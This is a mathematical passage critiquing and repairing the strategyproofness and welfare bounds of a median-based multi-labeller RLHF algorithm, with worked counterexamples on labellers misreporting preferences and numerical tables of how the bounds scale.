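Theorem 5.1 extends the result to systems that take *H* actions in a row. A labeller compares two whole sequences of actions that start from the same state. The vector $x_{i,j}$ becomes the difference between the sequences' total features, and $z_\pi$ becomes the average features over the states that a policy visits. If the averages for all policies together fill a box, the bound has the same form, with a coefficient $\nu_i$ in place of $\kappa_i$. This assumption is stronger than in the single-action case, since early actions restrict what the system can do later.

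The bound is proportional to $1/\gamma$, which grows rapidly with the number of steps *H*. Over *H* steps, reward differences can be *H* times as large, and the published curvature becomes $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-HLB}+e^{HLB})$. With *BL* = 1 and ten steps, $\gamma$ is about 1/22,000.

Two formulas also need correcting. The definition of $\Sigma_i$ for several steps omits the factor $1/n$, and without it the bound would appear to shrink as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The definition of $\nu_i$ uses the average features per step, but utility is the total reward, so the bound on total utility should be $H$ times as large.

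### Gaps in the proof

The objections below, which are not from the paper, concern the proof in its March 2025 version. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Kleine Buening and colleagues still describe the algorithm as approximately strategyproof under policy coverage assumptions.

One easily answered objection is that it makes no sense to say the bound holds "with probability at least $1-\delta$". The definition of $\varepsilon$-strategyproofness compares two expected utilities, and their difference is a single number once the pairs and the others' data are fixed. The proof is meant to show that for most draws of her honest marks, a labeller's utility is close to the most she could have obtained. On the remaining draws, which have probability at most $\delta$, she could lose up to $2BL$. Her expected gain from misreporting is therefore at most the stated bound plus $2BL\delta$.

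With $\delta$ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.1*BL* and does not shrink as *n* grows. A designer can instead set $\delta$ = 1/*n*, which reduces the term to 2*BL*/*n* and adds only a logarithm of *n* under the square root.

The middle bracket in the decomposition is a more serious problem. With one labeller, the median is her own parameter, so the algorithm maximises $m(\pi)$ and the bracket cannot be positive. With several labellers, the algorithm maximises the worst case over possible medians, which can lead to a different policy.

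For example, suppose every labeller's pairs cover directness and caution equally well, so that each ellipsoid is a disc, and suppose each disc has radius 0.1. The features can again take any values between −1 and 1. Labeller 1's true parameter is (3, 0.06), and her estimate is exactly right. The others' estimates are (2, 1) and (1, −1). The median for directness comes from the labeller whose estimate is (2, 1). The median for caution comes from labeller 1 and could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.16. The algorithm therefore returns (1, 0). Given her exact weights, it would return (1, 1).

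Over a disc of radius *r*, a policy's worst-case value is $\langle\hat\theta,z\rangle-r\|z\|$. Labeller 1's own worst case is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 for (1, 0) and 3.06 − 0.141 = 2.919 for (1, 1). The middle bracket is 2.919 − 2.9 = 0.019, which is positive, so the step in the proof is false. The consequences are mild here because her actual loss is only 0.06.

### Trading one feature for another through the ellipsoid

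A larger gain can arise because an ellipsoid links the features. The median argument treats each feature separately, but with an ellipsoid the worst-case weight on caution may depend on how direct the policy is. This invalidates the claim that a labeller whose own weights are known cannot gain when the others' weights are uncertain.

This example uses the same box and discs of radius 0.1. Labeller 1's true parameter is now (3, 1), so she wants both directness and caution. Labeller 2's estimate is (2, 0.06) and labeller 3's is (4, −1). Labeller 1 considers understating her taste for directness by reporting (1, 1).

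| | Labeller 1 honest, (3, 1) | Labeller 1 reports (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Directness median comes from | labeller 1 | labeller 2 |
| Caution median comes from | labeller 2 | labeller 2 |
| Set of possible medians | rectangle | disc |
| System's average features | (1, 0) | (1, 0.75) |
| Labeller 1's true utility | 3 | 3.75 |

If the labeller is honest, the two medians come from different people, so the algorithm can combine the lowest directness weight with the lowest caution weight, which is −0.04. Because that caution weight is negative, any caution above zero makes the worst case worse, so the system sets caution to 0.

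If labeller 1 misreports, both medians come from labeller 2, and the possible pairs of weights form a disc around (2, 0.06). For a policy with features (1, 0), the worst point in the disc is (1.9, 0.06), where the weight on caution is still positive, so adding caution improves the worst case. The improvement stops at a caution level of 0.75, where the worst point is (1.92, 0). Labeller 1 gains 0.75 without giving up any directness, since all three labellers want directness.

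More data doesn't remove this gain. If the radius shrinks to 0.01 and labeller 2's estimate is (2, 0.006), the system's choices are the same. So for every sufficiently large *n*, some data from the other labellers lets labeller 1 gain about 0.75, while the bound in Theorem 4.1 tends to zero. The theorem is therefore false as stated for ellipsoids. The same example refutes Theorem 5.1, which includes one-step decisions as a special case.

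In practice, labeller 1 would find the trick hard to use. If labeller 2's estimated weight on caution were −0.06, the same lie would set caution to −0.75 and make labeller 1 worse off by 0.75. If the estimate were further from zero than the disc's radius, the lie would change nothing. To gain from it, labeller 1 would need to know that labeller 2 is nearly indifferent to caution and on which side of zero the estimate will fall. But strategyproofness is meant to rule out gains from lying even when a labeller knows this much.

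### A repair with separate intervals

Replacing each ellipsoid with the smallest box that contains it lets each feature's weight vary independently of the others. Labeller *i*'s weight on feature *j* then has its own interval, $\hat\theta_{i,j}\pm w_{i,j}$, where $w_{i,j} = f\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}}$. Since the box contains the ellipsoid, it is at least as likely to contain the true parameter.

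With an odd number of labellers and features that range from −1 to 1, the possible medians for each feature run from the median of the labellers' lower limits to the median of their upper limits. The pessimistic policy sets the feature to 1 if this whole range is positive, to −1 if it is negative, and to 0 if it includes zero. A labeller's report on one feature does not affect the level of any other feature.

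Suppose labeller *i* has a positive weight on feature *j* and her interval contains it. Her upper limit is positive, so she already does all she can to prevent the level −1. If her lower limit is positive too, no other report could help her. If it is zero or below, a misreport might raise the feature from 0 to 1, as in the one-feature example. But then her interval reaches down to zero and also contains her true weight, so that weight is at most $2w_{i,j}$, and so is her gain. The argument for negative weights is the mirror image. Adding up the features, and allowing for the chance that her box misses her parameter,

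$$\text{gain}_i \le 2\sum_{j=1}^d w_{i,j}+2BL\delta \le 2\sqrt d\,\kappa_if+2BL\delta.$$

The last step holds because $\kappa_i^2$ is at least the average of $z^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}z$ over the corners of the box, and that average equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma_i^{-1}$.

This bound has an extra factor of up to $\sqrt d$ compared with Theorem 4.1, partly because it uses an ellipsoid that allows for errors in all the features at once. A designer could instead compute a narrower interval for each feature directly. When *n* is large enough for the estimates to be approximately normal, this would replace most of the extra $\sqrt d$ with a logarithm of *d*.

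The repaired bound also covers lies that fall outside the *ex ante* definition of a misreport. The argument compares a labeller's honest result with the best result that any set of labels could give her, so it doesn't require her labels to follow a Bradley-Terry model. Her expected gain stays within the bound even if she sees everyone else's labels, draws her own honest ones and then edits them one at a time.

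## How the bound depends on dimension, labellers and sample size

Theorem 4.1 hides the curvature $\gamma$ in its constant. With $\gamma$ written out, the bound on labeller *i*'s gain is

$$c\,\frac{\kappa_i}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where *c* no longer depends on any of the other quantities. The repair with separate intervals multiplies this expression by up to $2\sqrt d$ and adds a small term for the chance that a confidence set misses the truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no numerical values for their bound, and the calculations below are not from their paper.

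### More comparisons from each labeller

The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it requires four times as many comparisons from each labeller. This assumes the new pairs resemble the old ones, so that $\kappa_i$ stays the same.

Better-chosen pairs can lower the bound more. In an earlier example, 98% of a labeller's pairs differed in directness and 2% in caution, which gave $\kappa_i$ = 7.1. Suppose she has judged 1,000 such pairs and the designer gives her 960 more, all differing in caution. The two features are now equally covered, so $\kappa_i$ falls to 2. She has made slightly less than twice as many comparisons, but the bound falls to about a fifth of its old value (ignoring the logarithm, which doesn't change).

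### More labellers

The bound rises only slightly with the number of labellers, which appears only inside a logarithm. With *d* = 10, $\delta$ = 0.05 and *n* = 1,000, the square root is 0.133 for 100 labellers and 0.149 for 10,000, which makes the bound 12% larger.

The number of labellers *k* appears inside the logarithm because the welfare guarantee needs all *k* confidence sets to be correct at once, and $\delta$ is the probability that at least one is not. The bound on one labeller's gain needs only her own set to be correct, and the published proof of Theorem 4.1 ends with $\log(1/\delta)$. A designer who cared only about incentives could use the narrower confidence set based on $\log(1/\delta)$, which would remove *k* from the bound.

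A larger group of labellers doesn't lower the bound. Suppose there are 101 labellers, and on every feature 50 of the others clearly want more and 50 clearly want less. The median weight on every feature is then labeller 1's, and the system treats her as it would if she were the only labeller. Strategyproofness has to hold for any data from the others, including these, so the worst case is the same for 101 labellers as for one.

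Typical gains should fall as the group grows, because a labeller is rarely decisive. Take the repaired algorithm with an odd number of labellers and a feature that labeller *i* likes. A misreport helps her only if it turns an uncertain median into a clearly positive one, which requires that exactly half of the other *k* − 1 labellers have intervals entirely above zero. If each of the others has such an interval independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

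$$\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{(k-1)/2}.$$

| Labellers | Evenly split, *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* unknown, all values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| 101 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,001 | 2.5% | 3 in 100 billion | 0.1% |

Her expected gain on the feature is at most the chance that she is decisive times the largest gain available when she is. That chance falls as $1/\sqrt k$ if the group is evenly split, and exponentially if opinion leans one way. If the designer doesn't know how opinion leans and treats every *p* as equally likely, the chance is exactly 1/*k*. These figures average over the others' possible preferences, so they support only a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. A labeller who knew that the others were tied would still have the full incentive to misreport. By contrast, in pooled training, which Wojtowicz and colleagues describe as producing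 a weighted sum of the labellers' influences, one person's gain can be of order 1/*k* without averaging over the others' preferences.

For a fixed budget of labels, the gain bound is smaller when fewer people each judge more pairs. With 100,000 labels and *d* = 10, the square root is 0.039 for 10 people who each judge 10,000 pairs, 0.133 for 100 people with 1,000 each, and 0.45 for 1,000 people with 100 each. However, ten people may represent the population badly, and the gain bound does not include that risk.

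### The dimension hidden in the coverage coefficient

At first sight the bound grows only as $\sqrt d$. But $\kappa_i$ and $\gamma$ usually depend on *d* as well.

Take the box $[-1,1]^d$, and suppose each individual answer also has features between −1 and 1. Two answers then differ by at most 2 on any feature. The *j*-th diagonal entry of $\Sigma_i$ is the average squared difference on feature *j*, so it is at most 4, and the matching entry of $\Sigma_i^{-1}$ is at least 1/4. As in the repaired proof, $\kappa_i^2$ is at least the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma_i^{-1}$, so

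$$\kappa_i^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^d (\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj} \;\ge\; \frac d4, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \kappa_i \ge \frac{\sqrt d}{2}.$$

This, combined with the explicit factor of $\sqrt d$, makes the bound grow at least in proportion to $d/\sqrt n$. To keep the bound constant, the number of comparisons per labeller has to grow at least as the square of the number of features. Multiplying every feature by the same number doesn't help, because it leaves $\kappa_i$ unchanged.

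### The dimension hidden in the curvature

A corner of the box has length $\sqrt d$, so the cap *L* on the length of a feature vector must be at least $\sqrt d$. The rewards of two opposite corners can then differ by up to $2B\sqrt d$, and the corrected formula for the curvature gives

$$\frac1\gamma = 2+e^{2B\sqrt d}+e^{-2B\sqrt d}.$$

With *B* = 1, this is about 57 for four features, 560 for ten and 485 million for a hundred. The uncorrected formula that Zhu and colleagues published gives 26 for ten features.

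The exponential comes from comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that two good answers are hard to tell apart if each is compared only with a much worse one. Suppose two answers are worth 7 and 8. Against an answer worth 0, they win 99.91% and 99.97% of the time, and telling those rates apart reliably would take about 15,000 comparisons of each. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough to show that it is better.

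Chen and colleagues argue that the exponential dependence is a real weakness of earlier algorithms, not just a product of loose analysis. Their remedy, for systems that collect labels during training, works in stages. Each stage compares new answers with answers from the policy learned in the previous stage, which keeps the gaps small. They prove that the number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. But they assume that labellers are honest. If later pairs depend on earlier labels, a strategic labeller can influence which pairs she sees, and the argument that $\kappa_i$ is beyond her control no longer holds.

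A fixed set of pairs also avoids exponential growth in *d* if each pair differs on just one feature, by 2 units, and the pairs are divided equally among the features. No reward difference then exceeds 2*B*, so with *B* = 1 the factor $1/\gamma$ is 9.5 for any number of features. Each feature gets only *n*/*d* comparisons, which raises $\kappa_i$ from $\sqrt d/2$ to *d*/2. The bound therefore grows as $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$.

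The exponential growth also depends on holding *B* and the sides of the box fixed as features are added. If the box shrinks so that its corners stay at distance 1 from the origin, $1/\gamma$ is at most 9.5 for *B* = 1, and the bound still scales as $d/\sqrt n$. With a thousand features and *c* = 1, it still takes about 5.7 million comparisons per labeller to bring the bound below the largest possible gain.

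### What the bound amounts to with ten features

The table uses *d* = 10, *B* = 1, $\delta$ = 0.05 and the box $[-1,1]^{10}$, and sets the unknown constant *c* to 1. For this box and *B*, the largest possible gain is $2B\sqrt d$, about 6.3. In the columns for opposite corners, the two answers in every pair differ by 2 on every feature, and the pairs are balanced to give $\kappa_i$ its lowest possible value, 1.58. In the last column, the two answers in each pair differ on one feature, which gives $\kappa_i$ = 5.

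| *n* | *k* | Square root | Opposite corners, published $\gamma$ | Opposite corners, corrected $\gamma$ | One feature per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.133 | 5.4 | 117 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.149 | 6.0 | 132 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.042 | 1.7 | 37 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.013 | 0.54 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0042 | 0.17 | 3.7 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0047 | 0.19 | 4.2 | 0.22 |

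With 1,000 comparisons per labeller, which is a lot of work for one person, the published $\gamma$ gives a bound of 5.4, barely below the trivial limit. The corrected $\gamma$ gives 117, and bringing that down to 6.3 would take about 345,000 comparisons per labeller. Pairs that differ on one feature give much tighter bounds, but they also need far more than 1,000 comparisons before the bound is useful. The repair would multiply every bound in the table by 6.3.

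The true value of *c* is probably not 1, so the table is a better guide to how the bound changes than to its absolute size.

### How much a labeller can actually gain

The upper bound can be large even when no labeller can gain anything, as in the first row of the table. With *c* = 1 and the published $\gamma$, each interval extends 1.7 either side of the estimate. Since *B* = 1, no estimated weight can exceed 1, so every interval contains zero. The pessimistic policy therefore sets every feature to zero whatever the labellers do, which makes the algorithm strategyproof at *n* = 1,000. The corrected $\gamma$ makes the intervals wider, so the same result holds.

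A designer can justify narrower margins when *n* is large. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimation error is then approximately normal, with a spread that depends on the average curvature over the pairs a labeller judged. The constant $\gamma$ instead uses the flattest curvature that any pair could have. For balanced pairs of opposite corners and a labeller with weak preferences, the standard error of each weight is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.032 for 1,000 comparisons. To cover all 1,000 weights (ten for each of 100 labellers) with 95% confidence, the intervals must extend about 4.1 standard errors, or 0.13, either side.

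With these margins we can estimate the worst gain from below. Suppose there are 101 labellers, which hardly changes the margin, and labeller 1 has a true weight of 0.13 on each of the ten features. The others are evenly split on every feature, so she is decisive on all of them. If she is honest, her estimate for a given feature falls below 0.13 about half the time. Her interval then reaches zero and the system sets the feature to 0. If she instead labels as if each weight were 0.3, her intervals are almost always positive and the system sets the features to 1. Her expected gain is about

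$$10 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.13 \approx 0.6.$$

The upper bound for the same intervals is twice the sum of the margins, or 2.6. More generally, if *w* is the margin on each feature, the worst gain under the repaired algorithm is between about *dw*/2 and 2*dw* when *n* is large. For these pairs *w* shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound's growth as $d/\sqrt n$ reflects gains that a labeller could make if she were decisive on every feature. The exponential factor comes from assuming the flattest possible curvature and does not reflect achievable gains.

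If the others are instead split at random, labeller 1 is decisive on a given feature only 8% of the time, and her expected gain drops to about 0.05.

None of this fixes the original algorithm's vulnerability to misreporting. In the earlier example of trading one feature for another through an ellipsoid, a labeller could gain 0.75 no matter how many comparisons everyone made.

### Lower bounds

The lower bound that Kleine Buening and colleagues state in their Remark 4.4 is on suboptimality. They say that a construction like the one in Zhu and colleagues shows that any RLHF algorithm in their setting has a worst-case suboptimality of order at least $\sqrt{d/n}$.

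That construction has *d*/3 prompts with three answers each. For each prompt, the first answer is slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and the first answer rarely appears in the comparisons. If the difference is about as small as the estimation error, no algorithm can reliably tell which answer is better, so any algorithm will choose wrongly for a good share of the prompts. Zhu and colleagues show that the loss is at least of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ limits how poorly the data may cover the best policy. The labeller is honest, so this loss comes from having too little data.

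The remark is correct for one labeller but looks too strong for a large group. If *k* labellers each judge *n* well-chosen pairs, a system that averages their estimates has errors about $\sqrt k$ times smaller than a single labeller's, which suggests a limit nearer $\sqrt{d/(kn)}$.

No similar lower bound can hold for every algorithm, because labellers gain nothing by misreporting to a system that ignores their labels. A useful lower bound would have to show that any algorithm with good welfare allows gains of at least a certain size. Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues prove one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also gives only an upper bound on the gain, which it describes as not tight. That bound is for a different training rule, where each group wants the system to choose its favourite answer as often as possible.

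Research on voting has a lower bound on how often manipulation is possible. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) considers *k* voters who rank *m* ≥ 3 candidates at random (its *n* and *k*), and a voting rule at distance $\varepsilon$ from every rule that cannot be manipulated. The chance that some voter could profit by misreporting is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\,k^{67}\,m^{166}}.$$

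For 100 voters and three candidates, this bound is less than $10^{-252}$, so it has little practical value. It matters in theory because it shrinks only polynomially as voters are added, so manipulation cannot become exponentially rare when all rankings are equally likely. This fits the evenly split column of the table above, where the chance of being decisive falls only as $1/\sqrt k$. The theorem does not cover how much the voter would gain.

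## The welfare cost of taking medians

A rule that leaves labellers little to gain can still serve them badly, as a system that ignores every label does. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore also bound the suboptimality of their algorithm, which uses a pessimistic median of the labellers' estimated weights. Their Theorem 4.2 states that if every labeller is honest, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

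$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}.$$

The median term, on the left, accounts for the welfare lost by following the median instead of the average. The estimation term, on the right, accounts for the welfare lost by having only *n* comparisons from each labeller. The estimation term uses the coverage of the best policy alone, whereas the bound on the gain needed coverage of every policy.

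### Where the two terms come from

Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the labellers' true parameters and *m* their coordinate-wise median. Write $z^*$ and $\hat z$ for the average features of the best policy and the learned one. Since welfare is $\langle\bar\theta,z\rangle$, the loss splits as follows (this is a shortened form of the published derivation):

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi) = \langle\bar\theta-m,\;z^*-\hat z\rangle+\langle m,\;z^*-\hat z\rangle.$$

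If features range from −1 to 1, the first product is at most $2\sum_j|\bar\theta_j-m_j|$, so it is small when the median is close to the average on every feature.

The second product would be zero or negative if the algorithm knew *m*. In fact it knows only the set $\mathcal C$ of possible medians. When every confidence set contains the truth, *m* is in $\mathcal C$, and

$$\langle m,\hat z\rangle \;\ge\; \min_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\langle\theta,\hat z\rangle \;\ge\; \min_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\langle\theta,z^*\rangle,$$

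where the last step holds because the algorithm chose $\hat\pi$ for its worst case. The second product is therefore at most $\max_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\langle m-\theta,z^*\rangle$.

To bound this, Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the possible parameters with the true ones, one labeller at a time. For three labellers, the change in the median is the telescoping sum

$$\begin{aligned}\text{med}(\theta_1^*,\theta_2^*,\theta_3^*)-\text{med}(\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3) ={}& [\text{med}(\theta_1^*,\theta_2,\theta_3)-\text{med}(\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3)]\\ &+[\text{med}(\theta_1^*,\theta_2^*,\theta_3)-\text{med}(\theta_1^*,\theta_2,\theta_3)]\\ &+[\text{med}(\theta_1^*,\theta_2^*,\theta_3^*)-\text{med}(\theta_1^*,\theta_2^*,\theta_3)].\end{aligned}$$

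Each bracket changes one person's parameter, so that person's estimation error bounds it. With *k* labellers there are *k* brackets, and summing their bounds gives the factor *k*.

### The factor *k*

If *k* grows while *n* stays fixed, the median term shrinks but the estimation term grows slightly faster than *k*, so the bound soon exceeds the largest possible loss. For the bound to approach zero, *n* must grow faster than $k^2\log k$, so the total number of labels must grow faster than $k^3$.

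The factor comes from the method of proof. If no labeller's weight on a feature moves by more than 0.1, the median cannot move by more than 0.1 either, however many labellers there are. The telescoping sum allows for *k* separate moves of 0.1, which cannot all add up. Using the simpler fact, and the error radius *f* of the confidence sets, gives

$$\max_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\langle m-\theta,z^*\rangle \;\le\; 2f\sum_{j=1}^d|z^*_j|\,\max_i\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

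When labellers judge similar pairs that cover each feature separately, this amounts to replacing *k* with at most $\sqrt d$. The table shows the effect for *d* = 10 and $\delta$ = 0.05, with the constants and the coverage coefficient set to 1.

| Labellers | Median term | *n* for an estimation term of 0.1, with factor *k* | Same, with $\sqrt d$ instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 18 million | 17,600 |
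| 1,000 | 0.31 | 2 billion | 19,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 220 billion | 22,200 |

The new formula also closes a gap in the published proof, which assumes that covering the best policy is enough. Suppose most pairs differ equally in directness and caution. The algorithm can then learn the sum of a labeller's two weights but little about either weight alone. The policy (1, 1) is well covered because it depends only on the sum. Suppose also that there are three equal groups with weights (0.5, 2), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1), and that the algorithm knows each sum but could be wrong by 1 in either direction about how it divides between the two weights. The average and the median are both (0.5, 0.5), so the best policy is (1, 1), which has a welfare of 1. But the first group's weights could be (−0.5, 3) and the second's (3, −0.5), which would make the median (−0.5, −0.5). The algorithm therefore sets both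 features to 0 and loses all of that welfare.

### One labeller, or many who agree

Corollary 4.5 covers two cases in which the median equals the average, so the median term disappears. With a single labeller, the estimation term has no factor *k*, and the bound matches the one that Zhu and colleagues proved for ordinary reward learning. With *k* labellers who share the same reward parameter, the factor *k* remains, so the bound for a thousand people who agree completely is a thousand times weaker than the bound for one of them, even before counting the logarithm. The sharper argument removes this discrepancy.

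However, the algorithm wastes some of the information in a large group. In the earlier calculation, with 1,000 comparisons per labeller, each weight had a margin of ±0.13. If 101 labellers all have a true weight of 0.1 on some feature, the possible medians run from about −0.03 to 0.23. Because this range includes 0, the system sets the feature to 0, and everyone loses 0.1. Adding labellers doesn't narrow the range, because each margin depends on one person's comparisons. If the designer pooled the labels of people known to agree, the standard error would fall from 0.032 to about 0.003, and the sign of the weight would be obvious.

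### When the median is far from the average

The median term depends on Lemma A.2, which assumes that the labellers' true parameters are independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning roughly that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the coordinate-wise median and the average is then at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)/k}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread. Any bounded distribution is sub-Gaussian, so the cap *B* on parameters already guarantees the sub-Gaussian condition.

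The lemma is false. As *k* grows, the sample median approaches the population median and the sample mean approaches the population mean, and the two limits can differ.

Suppose the feature is how often a chatbot adds allergy warnings to recipes. For 70% of labellers the warnings are a slight nuisance, with a weight of −0.1, and the other 30% have allergies and a weight of 1. The mean weight is

$$0.7\times(-0.1)+0.3\times1 = 0.23,$$

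but the median is −0.1. If the feature runs from −1 to 1, the best policy sets it to 1, for a welfare of 0.23. With accurate estimates, the median rule sets it to −1, for a welfare of −0.23, and loses 0.46. More labellers make this outcome more certain. In a random sample of 101, the chance that the median comes out at 1 is only about 1 in 75,000. More comparisons can make it worse, because while the margin of error is wider than 0.1, the algorithm sets the feature to 0 and loses only 0.23.

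The proof's error is in how it counts labellers on one side of the mean. For the median to be at least *t* below the mean, at least half the labellers must be that far below it. Let *p* be the chance that a given labeller is. If *p* is less than 1/2, the chance that at least half are falls exponentially with *k*. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound *p* by $\exp(-c\,t^2/\sigma^2)$, then apply an inequality for *p* much smaller than 1/2. But for small *t* the exponential is close to 1, so the bound doesn't show that *p* is below 1/2. In the allergy example, *p* is 0.7 at *t* = 0.33.

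The same example refutes Corollary 4.6, which claims that with enough data the ratio of the learned policy's welfare to the best achievable welfare is at least $1-O(\sqrt{d\log(k/\delta)/k})$. That would be far above the $1/k$ limit on strategyproof rules outside the box. In the example the ratio is $-1$, so a system that ignored the labels and set the feature to 0 would do better.

In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Kleine Buening and colleagues still claim convergence to the optimal policy as the numbers of labellers and samples increase, and the only condition they name is policy coverage.

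### Repairing the theorem

One repair is to assume that each weight is equally likely to be above or below its mean, and that enough labellers are close to the mean. Suppose that for small *t*, the chance of a weight within *t* of the mean is at least *at* on each side, for some positive constant *a*. Then *p* is at most $\tfrac12-at$, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent variables, limits the chance of a median that far out to $\exp(-2ka^2t^2)$ on each side. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for large enough *k*, every feature's median is therefore within

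$$\frac1a\sqrt{\frac{\log(2d/\delta)}{2k}}$$

of its mean. This restores the $1/\sqrt k$ rate.

Symmetry alone does not guarantee that the median is close to the centre of the labellers' preferences. If half the population has a weight of −0.8 and half has 1.2, preferences are symmetric around 0.2, but for any odd number of labellers the median is −0.8 half the time. The system then loses about 0.4. Labellers who do cluster around a common centre need not all have the same spread. *The empirical median for estimating the common mean of heteroscedastic random variables* (Louati, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds of the same order on the median's error for symmetric variables whose spreads differ.

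The other repair makes no assumption about preferences and keeps the difference between average and median in the bound. Combining the steps above, for features between −1 and 1 and honest labellers, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{j=1}^d|\bar\theta_j-m_j| \;+\; 2f\sum_{j=1}^d|z^*_j|\max_i\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

The first sum contributes 0.66 in the allergy example, where the actual loss is 0.46. By a standard inequality, a mean and a median never differ by more than one standard deviation, so this sum is small whenever labellers nearly agree.

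A better estimate of the mean would not remove the loss. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) looks for the best way to estimate a population's mean from people who each want the estimate close to their own value. For normally distributed values, the median's mean squared error is only about 1.57 times that of the sample average. For values between 0 and 1 with any distribution, the median's worst-case squared error is 1/4, while the best truthful rules approach 1/16. Those rules add phantom voters, and evenly spaced phantoms are enough to reach 1/16 in the limit. But in the allergy example, phantoms spaced evenly between −1 and 1 still give an estimate of −0.1. Reward learning over a box uses only the sign of the estimate, which is still wrong.

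### Labellers who exaggerate

Theorem 4.2 assumes that labellers are honest, but the algorithm leaves some of them a small reason to exaggerate. Proposition 4.3 is meant to cover this case by extending the same bound to when everyone follows a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the other labellers do. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that they show such strategies exist, but their proof only describes what one would look like. They argue that it never reverses the sign of a weight and that exaggeration cannot increase the suboptimality.

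Under the *ex ante* definition, in which a labeller chooses a parameter before her labels exist, she may have no strategy that is best whatever the others report. Suppose she likes both directness and caution, each pair she labels differs on one feature, and her reported parameter can have length at most *B*. The more weight she reports on a feature, the more likely her interval for it is to be entirely positive. She should therefore put all her reported weight on directness if the other labellers are tied only on directness, and all of it on caution if they are tied only on caution, so no report is best in both cases. Removing the cap on length doesn't help, because a larger parameter would then always improve her chances a little more.

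A weakly dominant strategy can exist if labellers choose their marks directly. When the answers in each pair differ on one feature and each weight has a separate interval, a labeller can do no better than always marking the answer she prefers.

The claim that exaggeration does no harm also fails when preferences are skewed. Suppose three labellers give a single feature weights of −1, −0.1 and 2, the estimates are exact and the margin is 0.15. With honest labels, the possible medians run from −0.25 to 0.05, so the system sets the feature to 0. If the middle labeller labels as if her weight were −1, the whole range becomes negative, the system sets the feature to −1 and she gains 0.1. The average weight is 0.3, so welfare falls from 0 to −0.3 and the suboptimality rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

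### Strength of preference

The median does badly in the allergy example because it gives a mild dislike the same influence as a serious need. With a single feature, every strategyproof rule has this defect. We argued earlier that a deterministic rule cannot respond to strength of preference. The same argument covers randomised rules here, because labellers whose weights have the same sign rank all expected levels the same way, so the expected level can depend only on the signs of the weights.

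The welfare cost of this can be calculated by comparing the allergy population with a second one, in which 70% have a weight of −1 and 30% have a weight of 0.1. The signs are the same, so a strategyproof rule must choose the same expected level *z* for both. The mean weights are 0.23 and −0.67, so the losses are

$$0.23\,(1-z) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.67\,(1+z).$$

The larger of these two losses is smallest at *z* ≈ −0.49, where both are about 0.34. Any strategyproof rule, even a randomised one with unlimited data, therefore loses at least 0.34 in one of the two populations.

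Wojtowicz and colleagues face the same conflict, because their voting rules use only which side each person takes, while the policy with the highest welfare follows the weighted average of everyone's preferences.

Whether the median's answer is unjust depends partly on whether some labellers really care more than others. When two recipes differ by one unit of the warning feature, a labeller with an allergy marks the one she prefers 73% of the time, and a labeller who finds warnings a nuisance does so 52% of the time. The averaging rule treats this gap as a tenfold difference in how much they care. But a labeller who cares a great deal could also mark her preferred recipe only 52% of the time if she labels carelessly. A designer who doubts that consistent labelling reflects need therefore has some reason to count each person equally, even if lying is not a concern. That reason is weaker when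 there is other evidence of what is at stake, as with allergies.

A rule can respond more to the strength of labellers' preferences if it allows a small gain from misreporting. If each labeller can move the outcome only slightly by reporting a stronger preference, no one gains much by exaggerating, but the honest reports of a large minority can together move it a long way.

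## The gain when labels are pooled and answers are sampled

Pooled training gives each labeller only a small influence, provided the system samples its answers instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how such a system affects each labeller's welfare. A further calculation, not in their paper, shows that a labeller who supplies 1/*k* of the labels can gain at most about 0.28/*k* by misreporting, regardless of the number of features.

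### The impact vector

In their model, a system in use faces queries, each of which is a choice between two answers. Let $x_q$ be the features of the first answer to query *q* minus those of the second. A system with parameter $\theta$ gives the first answer with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,x_q\rangle)$, exactly as often as a Bradley-Terry labeller with that parameter would mark it. Labeller *i*'s utility, measured relative to a system that tosses a coin on every query, is

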